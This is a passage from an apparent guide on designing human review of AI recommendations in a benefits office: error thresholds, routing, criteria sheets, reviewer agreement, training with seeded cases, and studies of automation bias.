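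The table compares three hypothetical reviewers who each check the same 10,000 recommendations. Their results look very different, but their sensitivity is almost the same. To keep the sums simple, each missed error counts as 9 and each mistaken override as 1, whatever the recommendation was.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden, of 400 | Correct recommendations overridden, of 9,600 | Total cost |
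|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 336 (84%) | 1,536 (16%) | 2,112 |
| Boris | 392 (98%) | 4,800 (50%) | 4,872 |
| Chloe | 200 (50%) | 192 (2%) | 1,992 |

The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence in wrong cases and in correct ones. To calculate it, a researcher converts both percentages into positions on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other. Anna's 84% lies one standard deviation above the middle and her 16% lies one below, so her d′ is 2. Boris and Chloe also have a d′ of about 2, so they differ from Anna only in how much evidence they want before they override.

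Boris catches nearly every error, but his decisions cost more than the 3,600 the office would lose to the 400 errors if it accepted every recommendation without review. A manager who counted only caught errors would miss this and promote him. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who applied the 10% threshold perfectly would catch about 278 errors and make about 654 mistaken overrides, at a cost of about 1,750. To do much better, the office would have to raise sensitivity, for example with clearer files, more time or better training.

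Training can change a person's criterion without improving her sensitivity. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of studies of an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, players became more sceptical of all news and no better at telling true headlines from false ones. One of the exceptions was a study in India that hadn't balanced its headlines between the tests before and after the game. When Seabrooke and colleagues corrected this in an experiment with 150 Indian participants, they found no significant change in either criterion or sensitivity.

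Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. They gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated images from real ones. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, and accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, whereas several earlier courses had made people reject more real images. The sample is small, and the plausible range for the gain on real images is from less than 1 point to almost 28. Neither study tested reviewers of AI recommendations, but both suggest that an office should test how a course affects reviewers' judgments of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

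An office could also rely less on its reviewers' ability to judge the AI's answer. In Berger, Analytis and colleagues' *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person decides a case without seeing the AI's decision. If the two agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

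But while the tie-break procedure was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was right in 77% of the cases. With those figures, the advantage would disappear if a missed error were more than about three times as harmful as a mistaken override. In the benefits office, where 96% of recommendations are right, the same calculation would favour the tie-break procedure until a missed error was about 21 times as harmful. It is unknown whether the effects would be similar there, and the office would have to pay people to decide every claim from scratch.

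### Which outputs should a reviewer see?

Reading 10,000 files to find 400 errors is slow, so an office may prefer to send reviewers only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and the obvious approach is to choose outputs for review by that probability. Yu and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who gave classifiers a reject option, which lets them decline to decide when they aren't confident enough.

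If a review costs 0.45 and always finds the right answer, and an error costs 9, the system should send a reviewer every claim that it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong. The calculation is the same as for the reviewer's choice between accepting and escalating, except that here the AI system decides whether to escalate.

Later researchers tried to account for how well the human reviewer would handle a case. In learning to defer, an approach from 2018, developers train the routing component on experts' past decisions so that it sends a case to a person only if the person is likely to handle it better than the system. For instance, if reviewers are bad at reading self-employed people's accounts, the system might decide those claims itself even when it is unsure. Newer post-hoc methods add routing to a finished model without retraining it, which suits an office that bought its system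 from a vendor.

These methods are still closely related to Chow's rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that its method is equivalent to that rule under certain conditions. Setting the thresholds remains a practical problem. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) covers systems with two thresholds. For example, a benefits office might grant claims automatically above one score, refuse them below another, and send those in between to a person. The paper argues that earlier research offers plenty of theory about deferral but too little guidance on setting the two thresholds in practice.

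Yu and colleagues tested several methods of routing predictions to human reviewers, using a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They set a penalty of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If reviewers make no mistakes, these penalties mean that a person should review a "safe" prediction when its chance of error is above 1%, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%.

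Their more elaborate method estimated the risk of error from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day's data were. It ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence did. But on familiar data with a well-calibrated model, Chow's rule, the oldest method, worked best. It had a lower cost than the elaborate method, 0.416 per day against 0.567, and sent 31% of days to review instead of 44%. With a deliberately over-confident model, the cost of Chow's rule rose to 1.478, while that of the elaborate method was 0.566.

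Routing by confidence fails when a model is confident and wrong. Yu and colleagues also applied their model to ten river stations that it hadn't learned from, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. Chow's rule still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A check the researchers had added for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station. Reviewing everything was the cheapest option at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. Full review is a safe fallback, but it gives up the savings expected from routing.

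The same thing could easily happen with the farm workers in the benefits office. If the system treats a summer's wages as a year-round income, it may refuse their claims with 98% confidence, and no reviewer will see them. The office can guard against this by sending reviewers all claims with seasonal income, whatever the system's confidence, and a random sample of confident recommendations. Suppose 7,000 confident recommendations take effect without review and 70 of them are wrong. A random sample of 350 would contain three or four of these errors, which is enough to show that confident errors exist but probably not what causes them.

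Routing cases to reviewers raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model on those cases. On the days that Yu and colleagues' elaborate method sent to review, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time to break even. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the accuracy of final decisions from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Real reviewers might do worse than the simulation suggests, because cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too.

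Their time is limited as well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to experts who have a queue. The best threshold changes with the backlog, because each new question delays those behind it, and when the queue is full the model has to answer everything itself. This minimises the total cost, but it could be hard to defend in a benefits office. A claim that arrived on a busy Friday would get no human review, even though an identical one would get it on Tuesday. An office that wants to treat claimants equally has to keep the threshold constant and hire enough reviewers for its busy days.

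### From thresholds to written instructions

Reviewers don't calculate p for each file, so the office has to convert its thresholds into instructions they can follow. Reviewers seem to want such instructions. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading identified four needs, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks.

One way to write the instructions is to audit past claims and find out how often the system was wrong when a particular warning sign was present. Suppose the office examines three signs in recommendations to refuse:

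- The claimant's name has different spellings in two documents. The system was wrong in 6 of 300 such claims, or 2%. This is below 5%, so the reviewer can accept the refusal if nothing else is unusual.
- The claimant has seasonal income. The system was wrong in 50 of 200 claims, or 25%. The reviewer should escalate.
- The system counted the same wage twice, and without the mistake the claimant would qualify. The system was wrong in 57 of 60 claims, or 95%. The reviewer should override.

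These percentages apply only to the version of the system that the office audited. If the vendor fixes the seasonal income problem, the second instruction will waste specialists' time until somebody changes it. The office should date the criteria and recheck them after every update.

Some instructions shouldn't depend on percentages. A mandatory stop requires the reviewer to hold any recommendation with a certain feature, however plausible it looks. Factual checks are comparisons she makes in every file of a certain kind. Discretionary grounds permit an override without requiring one, and prohibited grounds are reasons she must never act on. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between interventions that a policy fixes in advance and those that a professional works out on the spot, and a good sheet allows both. Under their template, organisations also record who has the authority to do what.

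The sheet below is a short invented example for the benefits office.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Mandatory stops | Hold the recommendation and escalate it the same day if the file contains another person's documents, if a document that the system relied on is missing, or if the claimant reports having no food or nowhere to sleep. |
| Factual checks | For every refusal, compare the income that the system used with the payslips, and check that it counted each wage once. Override if the corrected figure means that the claimant qualifies. |
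| Escalation | Send refusals that involve seasonal income, self-employment or a change of household during the month to a specialist. |
| Discretionary grounds | You may override a refusal for a reason that is not on this sheet if evidence in the file supports it. Explain the reason in two sentences. |
| Prohibited grounds | Do not override because of a claimant's nationality, religion or manner, or to reach a number of overrides. Do not accept because the queue is long or because the system is confident. |
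| Authority | A reviewer may change a refusal to a grant. Only a specialist may change a grant to a refusal. The team leader may suspend recommendations for one type of claim. The head of the office may suspend the whole system, and only she may restart it. |
| Suspension | Suspend one type of claim if reviewers find the same fault in five refusals in a week. Suspend the system if a monthly audit of 200 random recommendations finds 16 or more errors. |

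The sheet treats refusals and grants differently because their consequences differ. A reviewer can overturn a refusal alone but has to persuade a specialist before overturning a grant. EU banks follow a similar principle when they limit how far an officer may improve a borrower's grade.

The last trigger depends on how many errors chance alone would produce. If 4% of recommendations are wrong, an audit of 200 will find eight errors on average. It would find 16 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so a result that high probably means the system has become worse. A trigger of ten errors would give earlier warning, but it would stop a system whose error rate was still 4% in more than one month out of four. The office should agree on the number before it sees any results, because after a bad month managers will have reasons to explain it away.

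### Testing the criteria with two reviewers

Before an office relies on a criteria sheet, it should check whether different reviewers apply it the same way. It can do this with a double review, in which two reviewers decide the same claims without seeing each other's answers. For example, Anna and Chloe might each use the draft sheet on the same 200 recommendations to refuse claims.

| | Chloe overrides | Chloe accepts | Total |
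|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna overrides** | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| **Anna accepts** | 8 | 160 | 168 |
| **Total** | 28 | 172 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 claims, or 90%. This sounds excellent, but both of them accept most recommendations, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that two people could achieve beyond chance:

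κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Anna overrides 16% of the claims and Chloe 14%. If they did so at random, they would both override 0.16 × 0.14 = 2.2% of claims and both accept 0.84 × 0.86 = 72.2%, so chance agreement is about 74.5%. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, which is (0.900 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

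Kappa has no natural pass mark, and it also depends on how common overrides are. It can be low for two careful reviewers if hardly any claims in the pilot need an override. A random set of 200 claims would contain only about eight errors, so the office should add difficult claims and keep the mix the same when it compares two versions of the sheet.

The 20 disagreements are more useful than the number. Somebody should go through them with both reviewers and ask which line of the sheet each was following. If most of them concern claimants who had moved house, the sheet probably needs a line about moving. If Anna had overridden 19 of the 20 and Chloe only one, the wording might be fine and Anna might be acting on less evidence than Chloe. The office can then revise the sheet and try it on new claims.

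High agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two people who misread a rule about seasonal income in the same way can agree on every farm worker's claim and still be wrong. The pilot should therefore include some claims whose correct answers the office already knows.

### Fixed rules or discretion?

A detailed sheet makes reviewers more consistent, and some experimental evidence suggests it also makes them more accurate. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people label images, each following clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. A rule fixes the result in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a standard leaves a judgement to the person applying it, like a ban on driving at excessive speed.

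People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with standards. They also found their instructions more helpful and had trouble with fewer images. A bonus for accuracy added only 3%. But following rules took time, and the group with both rules and a bonus spent 32% more time per image than the group with neither. A benefits office that lengthens its sheet can therefore expect its reviewers to finish fewer files.

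This evidence somewhat overstates the case for rules, because the researchers knew the correct label for every image and could write rules that led to it. A benefits office can do the same for double-counted wages, but not for a situation nobody there has anticipated. Laux and colleagues explain that economists who study law generally expect rules to work best for frequent, similar cases and standards for rare, varied ones. An office that gets hundreds of wage claims a week would do well to write a rule for those and use a standard for the kinds of claim it rarely sees.

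Relying on rules alone has a more basic problem. If the office can state exactly when a recommendation is wrong, it can usually program that check into the software, which will apply it consistently to all 10,000 claims. The office keeps reviewers partly for cases the rules don't anticipate, such as the woman who separated from her husband halfway through the month. Reviewers who may act only on listed grounds would have to let that refusal stand, even if they could see that it was wrong.

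Discretion leaves more room for prejudice, and claimants with identical files may get different answers depending on who reviews them. Discretion may also become less flexible over time. Laux and colleagues suggest that people who work with a vague standard may turn it into a simple private rule, such as treating every picture of a bleeding person as violent. Ten reviewers with full discretion could therefore end up with ten different rules that the office has neither seen nor approved.

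The best arrangement is probably fixed rules for common, checkable errors, plus one open ground that requires a written reason. The open ground on the sample sheet applies only to refusals, where a mistaken override does less harm. The office can read the written reasons every few months. If fifteen of them concern couples who separated during the month, it can write a rule for such claims and keep the open ground for cases it hasn't foreseen.

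## What should reviewer training contain?

A reviewer can follow a criteria sheet only if she recognises the situations it describes. She has to know what a double-counted wage looks like in a real file, where to find the payslips, and what will happen to her if she wrongly overrules the system. Gaube and colleagues say organisations should explicitly designate and train the people who oversee an AI system, and match their knowledge and skills to the task. The AI Act doesn't set a syllabus, so the benefits office has to write its own.

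### A curriculum for the benefits office

| Part | What the reviewer learns | Why she needs it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The system checks income and household rules. It reads only uploaded documents, so it misses anything the claimant explained by phone. | She can tell when she knows something that the system doesn't. | Law and guidance |
| Error rates by type of case | About 4% of all recommendations are wrong, but 25% of refusals with seasonal income are. | She can spend her time where errors are common. | Experiments with mixed results |
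| Typical failures | Real files with double-counted wages, missing documents and misread households | People guard better against failures they have experienced. | Small laboratory experiments |
| Independent evidence | Which documents to open for each type of claim | She can't find an error in the system's summary by rereading the summary. | An association in one experiment, medical guidance |
| Applying the criteria | Deciding closed claims with the sheet beside her | She learns to choose between accepting, overriding and escalating. | Experiments on learning from feedback |
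| Authority to disagree | Who will back her, and that the office won't punish an honest mistake | A reviewer who fears trouble may accept whatever the system recommends. | Guidance |
| Writing a reason | One or two sentences that a colleague can check against the file | Other people need to understand the override later. | Professional custom |

A single page can cover the AI's purpose, limits and error rates. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave participants a "human-AI card" of this kind before they worked with an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs. The card listed average accuracy as 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. Someone who knew only the average would trust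 the AI too much on the pictures where it was weakest. But the control group also received the card, so the experiment can't show how much the card helped.

The office should put the reviewer's authority in writing, and the head of the office should explain it in person. Trainees could also practise disagreeing, for instance by defending an override to a team leader who argues for the system. The office still has to correct reviewers who make many mistaken overrides, but it can do this with more training and without punishing anyone for a single case.

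Reviewers also need practice writing reasons for their overrides. An analyst can do very little with a reason like "income wrong". In one useful exercise, a colleague tries to find the error using only the trainee's reason and the file. If the colleague can't find it, the reason needs more detail.

### Letting reviewers experience failures

Most training courses warn people that the system makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether letting people experience some of those mistakes during practice helps. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by opening readings from tanks, valves and sensors.

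All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, after hearing that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in this practice, and the experimenter gave feedback after each round so that they noticed the misses. For the others, it worked perfectly. Then everyone worked for 100 minutes on 14 more faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

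| Result in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had already experienced a failure did much better at the first missed alarm than those who had only heard a warning. The warned students caught up after that, because they had now seen a failure themselves. In a benefits office, they would have learned from a failure on a real family's claim.

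The experience didn't help participants catch the wrong diagnosis, though. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their group in which the aid instead gave false diagnoses during practice. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. The benefits office should therefore include in its training every kind of failure it knows about, such as wrong refusals, wrong grants and missing documents that the system didn't flag. A trainee who has practised only on wrong refusals may still approve wrong grants without much thought.

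The experiment also supports teaching reviewers which evidence to open. On the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it. This is only an association, and careful students may have been better at the task anyway. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to disprove it.

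Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest two explanations for errors of this last kind. People may see the contradictory information and discount it, or they may look at it without taking it in. A benefits trainee can guard against the second by writing down the income from the payslips before she sees the system's figure. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, similarly recommends that doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, make their own assessment first and then check the AI's advice for contradictions in a structured way. This is a recommendation, not a tested course.

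Practice with failures can make reviewers trust a system too little. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences with the aid did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

The proportion of errors in the practice set could cause the same problem. Suppose half of the practice claims contain errors, and a trainee comes to expect that rate in live work. A clue that should raise her estimate of the chance of an error from 4% to only the 10% threshold will instead raise it from 50% to about 73%, and she will override with confidence. Trainers should tell trainees the real error rate and end the course with a long batch of claims in which only about one in 25 is wrong.

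*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Bahner and colleagues' results are consistent with this if prevention means elimination, because 18% of the students with experience still overlooked a fault. But reducing the share from 80% to 18% is a considerable improvement. How long it lasts is less certain, since the students took the test on the day they practised.

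### Teaching reviewers where the system is weak

Seeing a few failures doesn't tell a reviewer which of tomorrow's claims deserve suspicion. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose practice examples that do. They assumed that people handle a new case by remembering similar ones, so each example should represent a whole group of cases. In the benefits office, their method would work like this:

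1. Collect past claims with known answers, and work out for each one whether the system or an unaided reviewer is more likely to be right.
2. Have software arrange the claims on a kind of map, with similar claims close together.
3. Find the example, and the area around it, that would reduce errors the most if reviewers learned to rely on the system, or on themselves, throughout that area.
4. Add more examples in the same way, each time counting only the errors that the earlier examples wouldn't already prevent.

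If the same choice is right for every claim within an area, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the error reduction that the best possible set of examples would achieve. The guarantee assumes an idealised learner who remembers every example and applies it to exactly the right cases.

The trainee first decides the example herself. She then sees the correct answer, the system's answer, and whether it was better to rely on the system or decide alone. Next, she compares two cases from the same area, one where she should rely on the system and one where she should decide alone. For example, one case might involve a fruit picker who earns nothing in winter, and the other a school cook whose employer spreads her pay over twelve months. Both have seasonal jobs, but only the fruit picker's income is likely to cause the system to make an error. Finally, the trainee writes her own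 rule.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. People who took the lessons scored 58.2 out of 100, while those who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers during the test scored 57.6. The group that took the lessons did better on questions they chose to answer themselves, but worse on those they left to the AI.

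Only 25 of the 50 people in the lessons worked out the right rules. Some wrote rules that were far too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good only at musicians. Those with the right rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. The first group may have scored higher partly because they were more attentive, since the study did not assign who would understand the lesson.

In the 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues gave learners a rule instead of having them form their own. Their software looked for groups of cases in which people's habits of relying on the AI, or ignoring it, led to the most errors. A language model described each group, then revised the description when the software found cases that didn't fit. In one example, the first description was of night-time highways in various weather, and the revisions added that the highways had little traffic. Trainees answered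 an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw the description, advice on whether to rely on the AI, and more pictures from the same group.

The results differed sharply between the two tasks they tried:

| Accuracy | Traffic lights in blurred photographs | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
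| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by more than five points, a statistically significant gain, and people also decided faster. The lessons had no effect on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues think this was partly because the explanations from the AI, GPT-3.5, often included statements of uncertainty, so people already knew when to be careful. The AI was also far better at the questions than they were.

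A simpler course in the traffic-light study left out the written rules and gave people practice and feedback on examples chosen by a different method. People who took it reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. But their result differed from that of the full course by about two points, with 50 people in each group, so the difference could easily be chance. The written rules may have helped less than the practice did.

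The AI systems in these experiments are now outdated, but the main lesson is probably still that such teaching works when errors follow a pattern people can recognise but haven't yet noticed. A result from one task may not hold for another, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the kind of AI support that helped people follow correct predictions and recover from wrong ones varied between tasks.

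A good system may not have obvious weak areas. In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues examined one of the best question-answering models of the time and found only a few small areas of error, so they built a simulated AI instead. The benefits office could have similar trouble, because a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about 40 errors. If these are spread over a dozen causes, there won't be enough of each to show a pattern. The office would have to add errors from appeals and complaints, even though those don't represent all claims.

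### Practice on seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer, deliberately added to a reviewer's queue. For training, the benefits office can use closed claims whose answers a specialist has confirmed. The trainee decides each claim as if it were live, and the software immediately shows her the correct answer, the document that proves it, and whether the system was right. Claims she gets wrong return at the end of the session, as missed cases did in Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 lessons.

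The feedback matters because live work provides so little. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from a language model and learned the right answer each time. Within a few rounds, they adjusted their reliance on the model to its accuracy. The paper also points out that people mostly ask such models about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to notice without outside help.

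A trainer can use the same method to teach people how far to trust the system's reported confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants saw only the confidence that an AI reported, judged whether its answer was right, and immediately found out. To do well, they had to learn how likely the AI was to be right at each level of reported confidence. In the benefits office, the system might report 98% confidence in its refusals of claims with seasonal income but be right about only 75% of them. After judging a few dozen such claims with feedback, a trainee has a good chance of noticing that the reported confidence is unreliable for these claims.

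Feedback should show reviewers the document as well as a score, because they can know how often a system is wrong and still miss the error in a file. The sepsis review recommends simulations that give doctors deliberately wrong AI advice, and the Spanish guideline's forced error mode would serve the same purpose for officials, but neither includes a measurement of how well this works.

### A training case from the benefits office

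The claimant in this invented case works in a supermarket. To qualify, she must have earned less than €1,500 in September. The system recommends refusing her claim, reports 97% confidence, and gives her September income as €1,960.

The error comes from a duplicate document. The claimant uploaded a photograph of her payslip for €980, and her employer sent the same payslip as a PDF with her surname misspelt. The system treated the two copies as wages from two jobs. Her real income was €980, so she qualifies.

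The trainee follows the criteria sheet, opening both documents and noting the employer, pay period, payroll number and amount. Everything matches except the surname, and the shared payroll number shows there was only one wage.

She overrides the refusal, selects the reason code "wage counted twice" and adds, "The photo and the employer's PDF show the same September payslip, payroll number 4471. The correct income is €980, and the limit is €1,500." The software confirms her decision and shows the two documents side by side. Her trainer later reads the reason and finds that it gives enough information to check the case.

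If she had accepted the refusal, the software would have recorded a missed error and given her another duplicate payslip later in the session. If she had escalated the claim, the claimant would still have received the right answer, but the feedback should explain that the file already contained the answer, so she didn't need to ask the specialist.

The next claim also has two payslips for €980 and a recommendation to refuse, but the employers and payroll numbers are different because the claimant cleans offices for two companies. The refusal is correct. A trainee who has only learned to be suspicious of equal amounts will override it, then learn from the feedback that she should have compared the employers and payroll numbers.

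### Qualifying for live work

Before a reviewer decides real claims, the office should test her on seeded cases without feedback. Overall accuracy is a poor pass mark because a trainee who accepts every AI output would score 96% on a test with the live error rate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends judging people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately. In one of its studies, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made participants more confident but no more accurate, so a trainee's confidence isn't a good sign that she is ready.

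*Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives exact measures of over-reliance and under-reliance for cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In these cases, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person then switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that the person doesn't switch to. The office can calculate both if trainees decide each claim before they see the AI's recommendation. But the measures leave out cases in which the trainee and the AI make the same mistake. Those mistakes harm claimants just as much, so the office should base the pass mark on every AI error the trainee misses.

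Suppose the test has 50 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones. To pass, a trainee must catch at least 33 of the wrong ones and override no more than 10 of the correct ones. The three hypothetical reviewers from the discussion of thresholds would typically score as follows.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 50 | Mistaken overrides, of 100 | Overall accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 42 | 16 | 84% | Fails on mistaken overrides |
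| Boris | 49 | 50 | 66% | Fails on mistaken overrides |
| Chloe | 25 | 2 | 82% | Fails on missed errors |

Anna and Chloe have nearly the same overall accuracy, but Anna should require more evidence before she overrides, and Chloe should require less. A reviewer with the same ability who applied the 10% threshold perfectly would catch about 35 errors and make about 7 mistaken overrides, so these marks are demanding but achievable.

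The test needs plenty of wrong recommendations. A trainee who catches only half of all errors in the long run has less than a 2% chance of catching at least 33 out of 50, but about a one in six chance of catching at least seven out of ten. A trainee who catches 70% in the long run would still miss too many errors to pass the longer test about one time in five, so the office should let trainees who fail try again with new claims. It should also limit escalations, or a trainee could pass by sending everything to a specialist.

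There are good reasons to have two pass marks, but the exact numbers are the office's own choice. The office can check them by auditing new reviewers' first few months to see whether those who scored higher on the test also do better on live claims. Some may not, because the test contains more errors than ordinary work and reviewers know they are being tested.

### Refresher training after an update

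A reviewer's knowledge of the system becomes outdated when the vendor changes it. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) note that a person's idea of when to rely on an AI has to change whenever the AI does. An email announcing the new version probably isn't enough, because the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment carried over little from one kind of failure to another. This is an inference, since neither study tested an update.

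The office can prepare a refresher by running the new version on old claims with known answers. Suppose the old version made 80 errors on 2,000 claims and the new one makes 60. The update has fixed 35 of the old errors, mostly in claims with seasonal income. It has also introduced 15 errors of a kind the reviewers have never seen, all in claims from people who rent from a relative.

The refresher should therefore include those 15 claims, some similar claims that the system gets right, and a revised page of error rates. If the seasonal income problem is confirmed to be gone, the office should also tell reviewers to stop escalating those claims. Before the new version goes live, a short test with the same two pass marks would show who needs more practice. Many employers also hold a refresher every year by custom, whether or not anything has changed. An office could choose the interval better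 by retesting a few reviewers after three, six and nine months.

### Keeping reviewers able to do the task unaided

A reviewer who always starts from the system's answer may gradually lose the ability to reach her own. Manzey and colleagues list this loss of skill among the known risks of automation. Their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, compared three aids that did different amounts of the work. Only the aid that did the most caused problems when people returned to manual work. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show what happens to a caseworker over several years.

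Experience at the underlying task also seems to make reviewers somewhat less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Experienced radiologists may also differ from beginners in other ways, such as being more willing to disagree. The study is a reason to keep reviewers skilled, but it doesn't show that any particular amount of practice would do so.

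The benefits office could hide the system's recommendation on 20 randomly chosen claims per reviewer each week. The reviewer works out the income, applies the rules and records her decision before seeing the recommendation. If the two differ, a specialist decides the claim and tells her the result. She has to decide these claims anyway, so the main burden is the extra time each one takes without the system's help.

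## Why do trained reviewers still miss errors and override correct outputs?

A reviewer who passes the office's qualifying test has shown that she can find errors when she knows she is being tested. In live work, errors are rarer, the queue is longer and nobody tells her whether she was right. Recent experiments with doctors and teachers suggest that professionals working in much better conditions still accept many wrong recommendations they could have corrected, and reject some that were right.

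### Doctors with a faulty AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

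Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 8 to 20. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Reading a wrong recommendation may lower scores even more than this, because doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a consultation rate of about 70% in both groups.

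A good deal of damage remained after the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. The sample is also small, and the results cover 44 participants while the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled. The course may have lacked practice with an aid that failed, which worked best for Bahner and colleagues' engineering students.

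A system that works well when a reviewer learns to use it may also get worse later. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set the AI's answers by hand, so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

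The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and the participants accepted 42% of them. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline.

Eighteen of the participants described in the paper as physicians were final-year medical students. Experience made no difference to the results, though few of the participants were senior. Participants had only a recording, a picture of the sound and a line or two about the patient. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different sound as an extra sign that something was wrong, so nobody can separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors. A real system would rarely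 collapse so completely within 40 cases. A slower decline would do less harm per case, but it would probably be even harder to notice.

### Overriding correct recommendations

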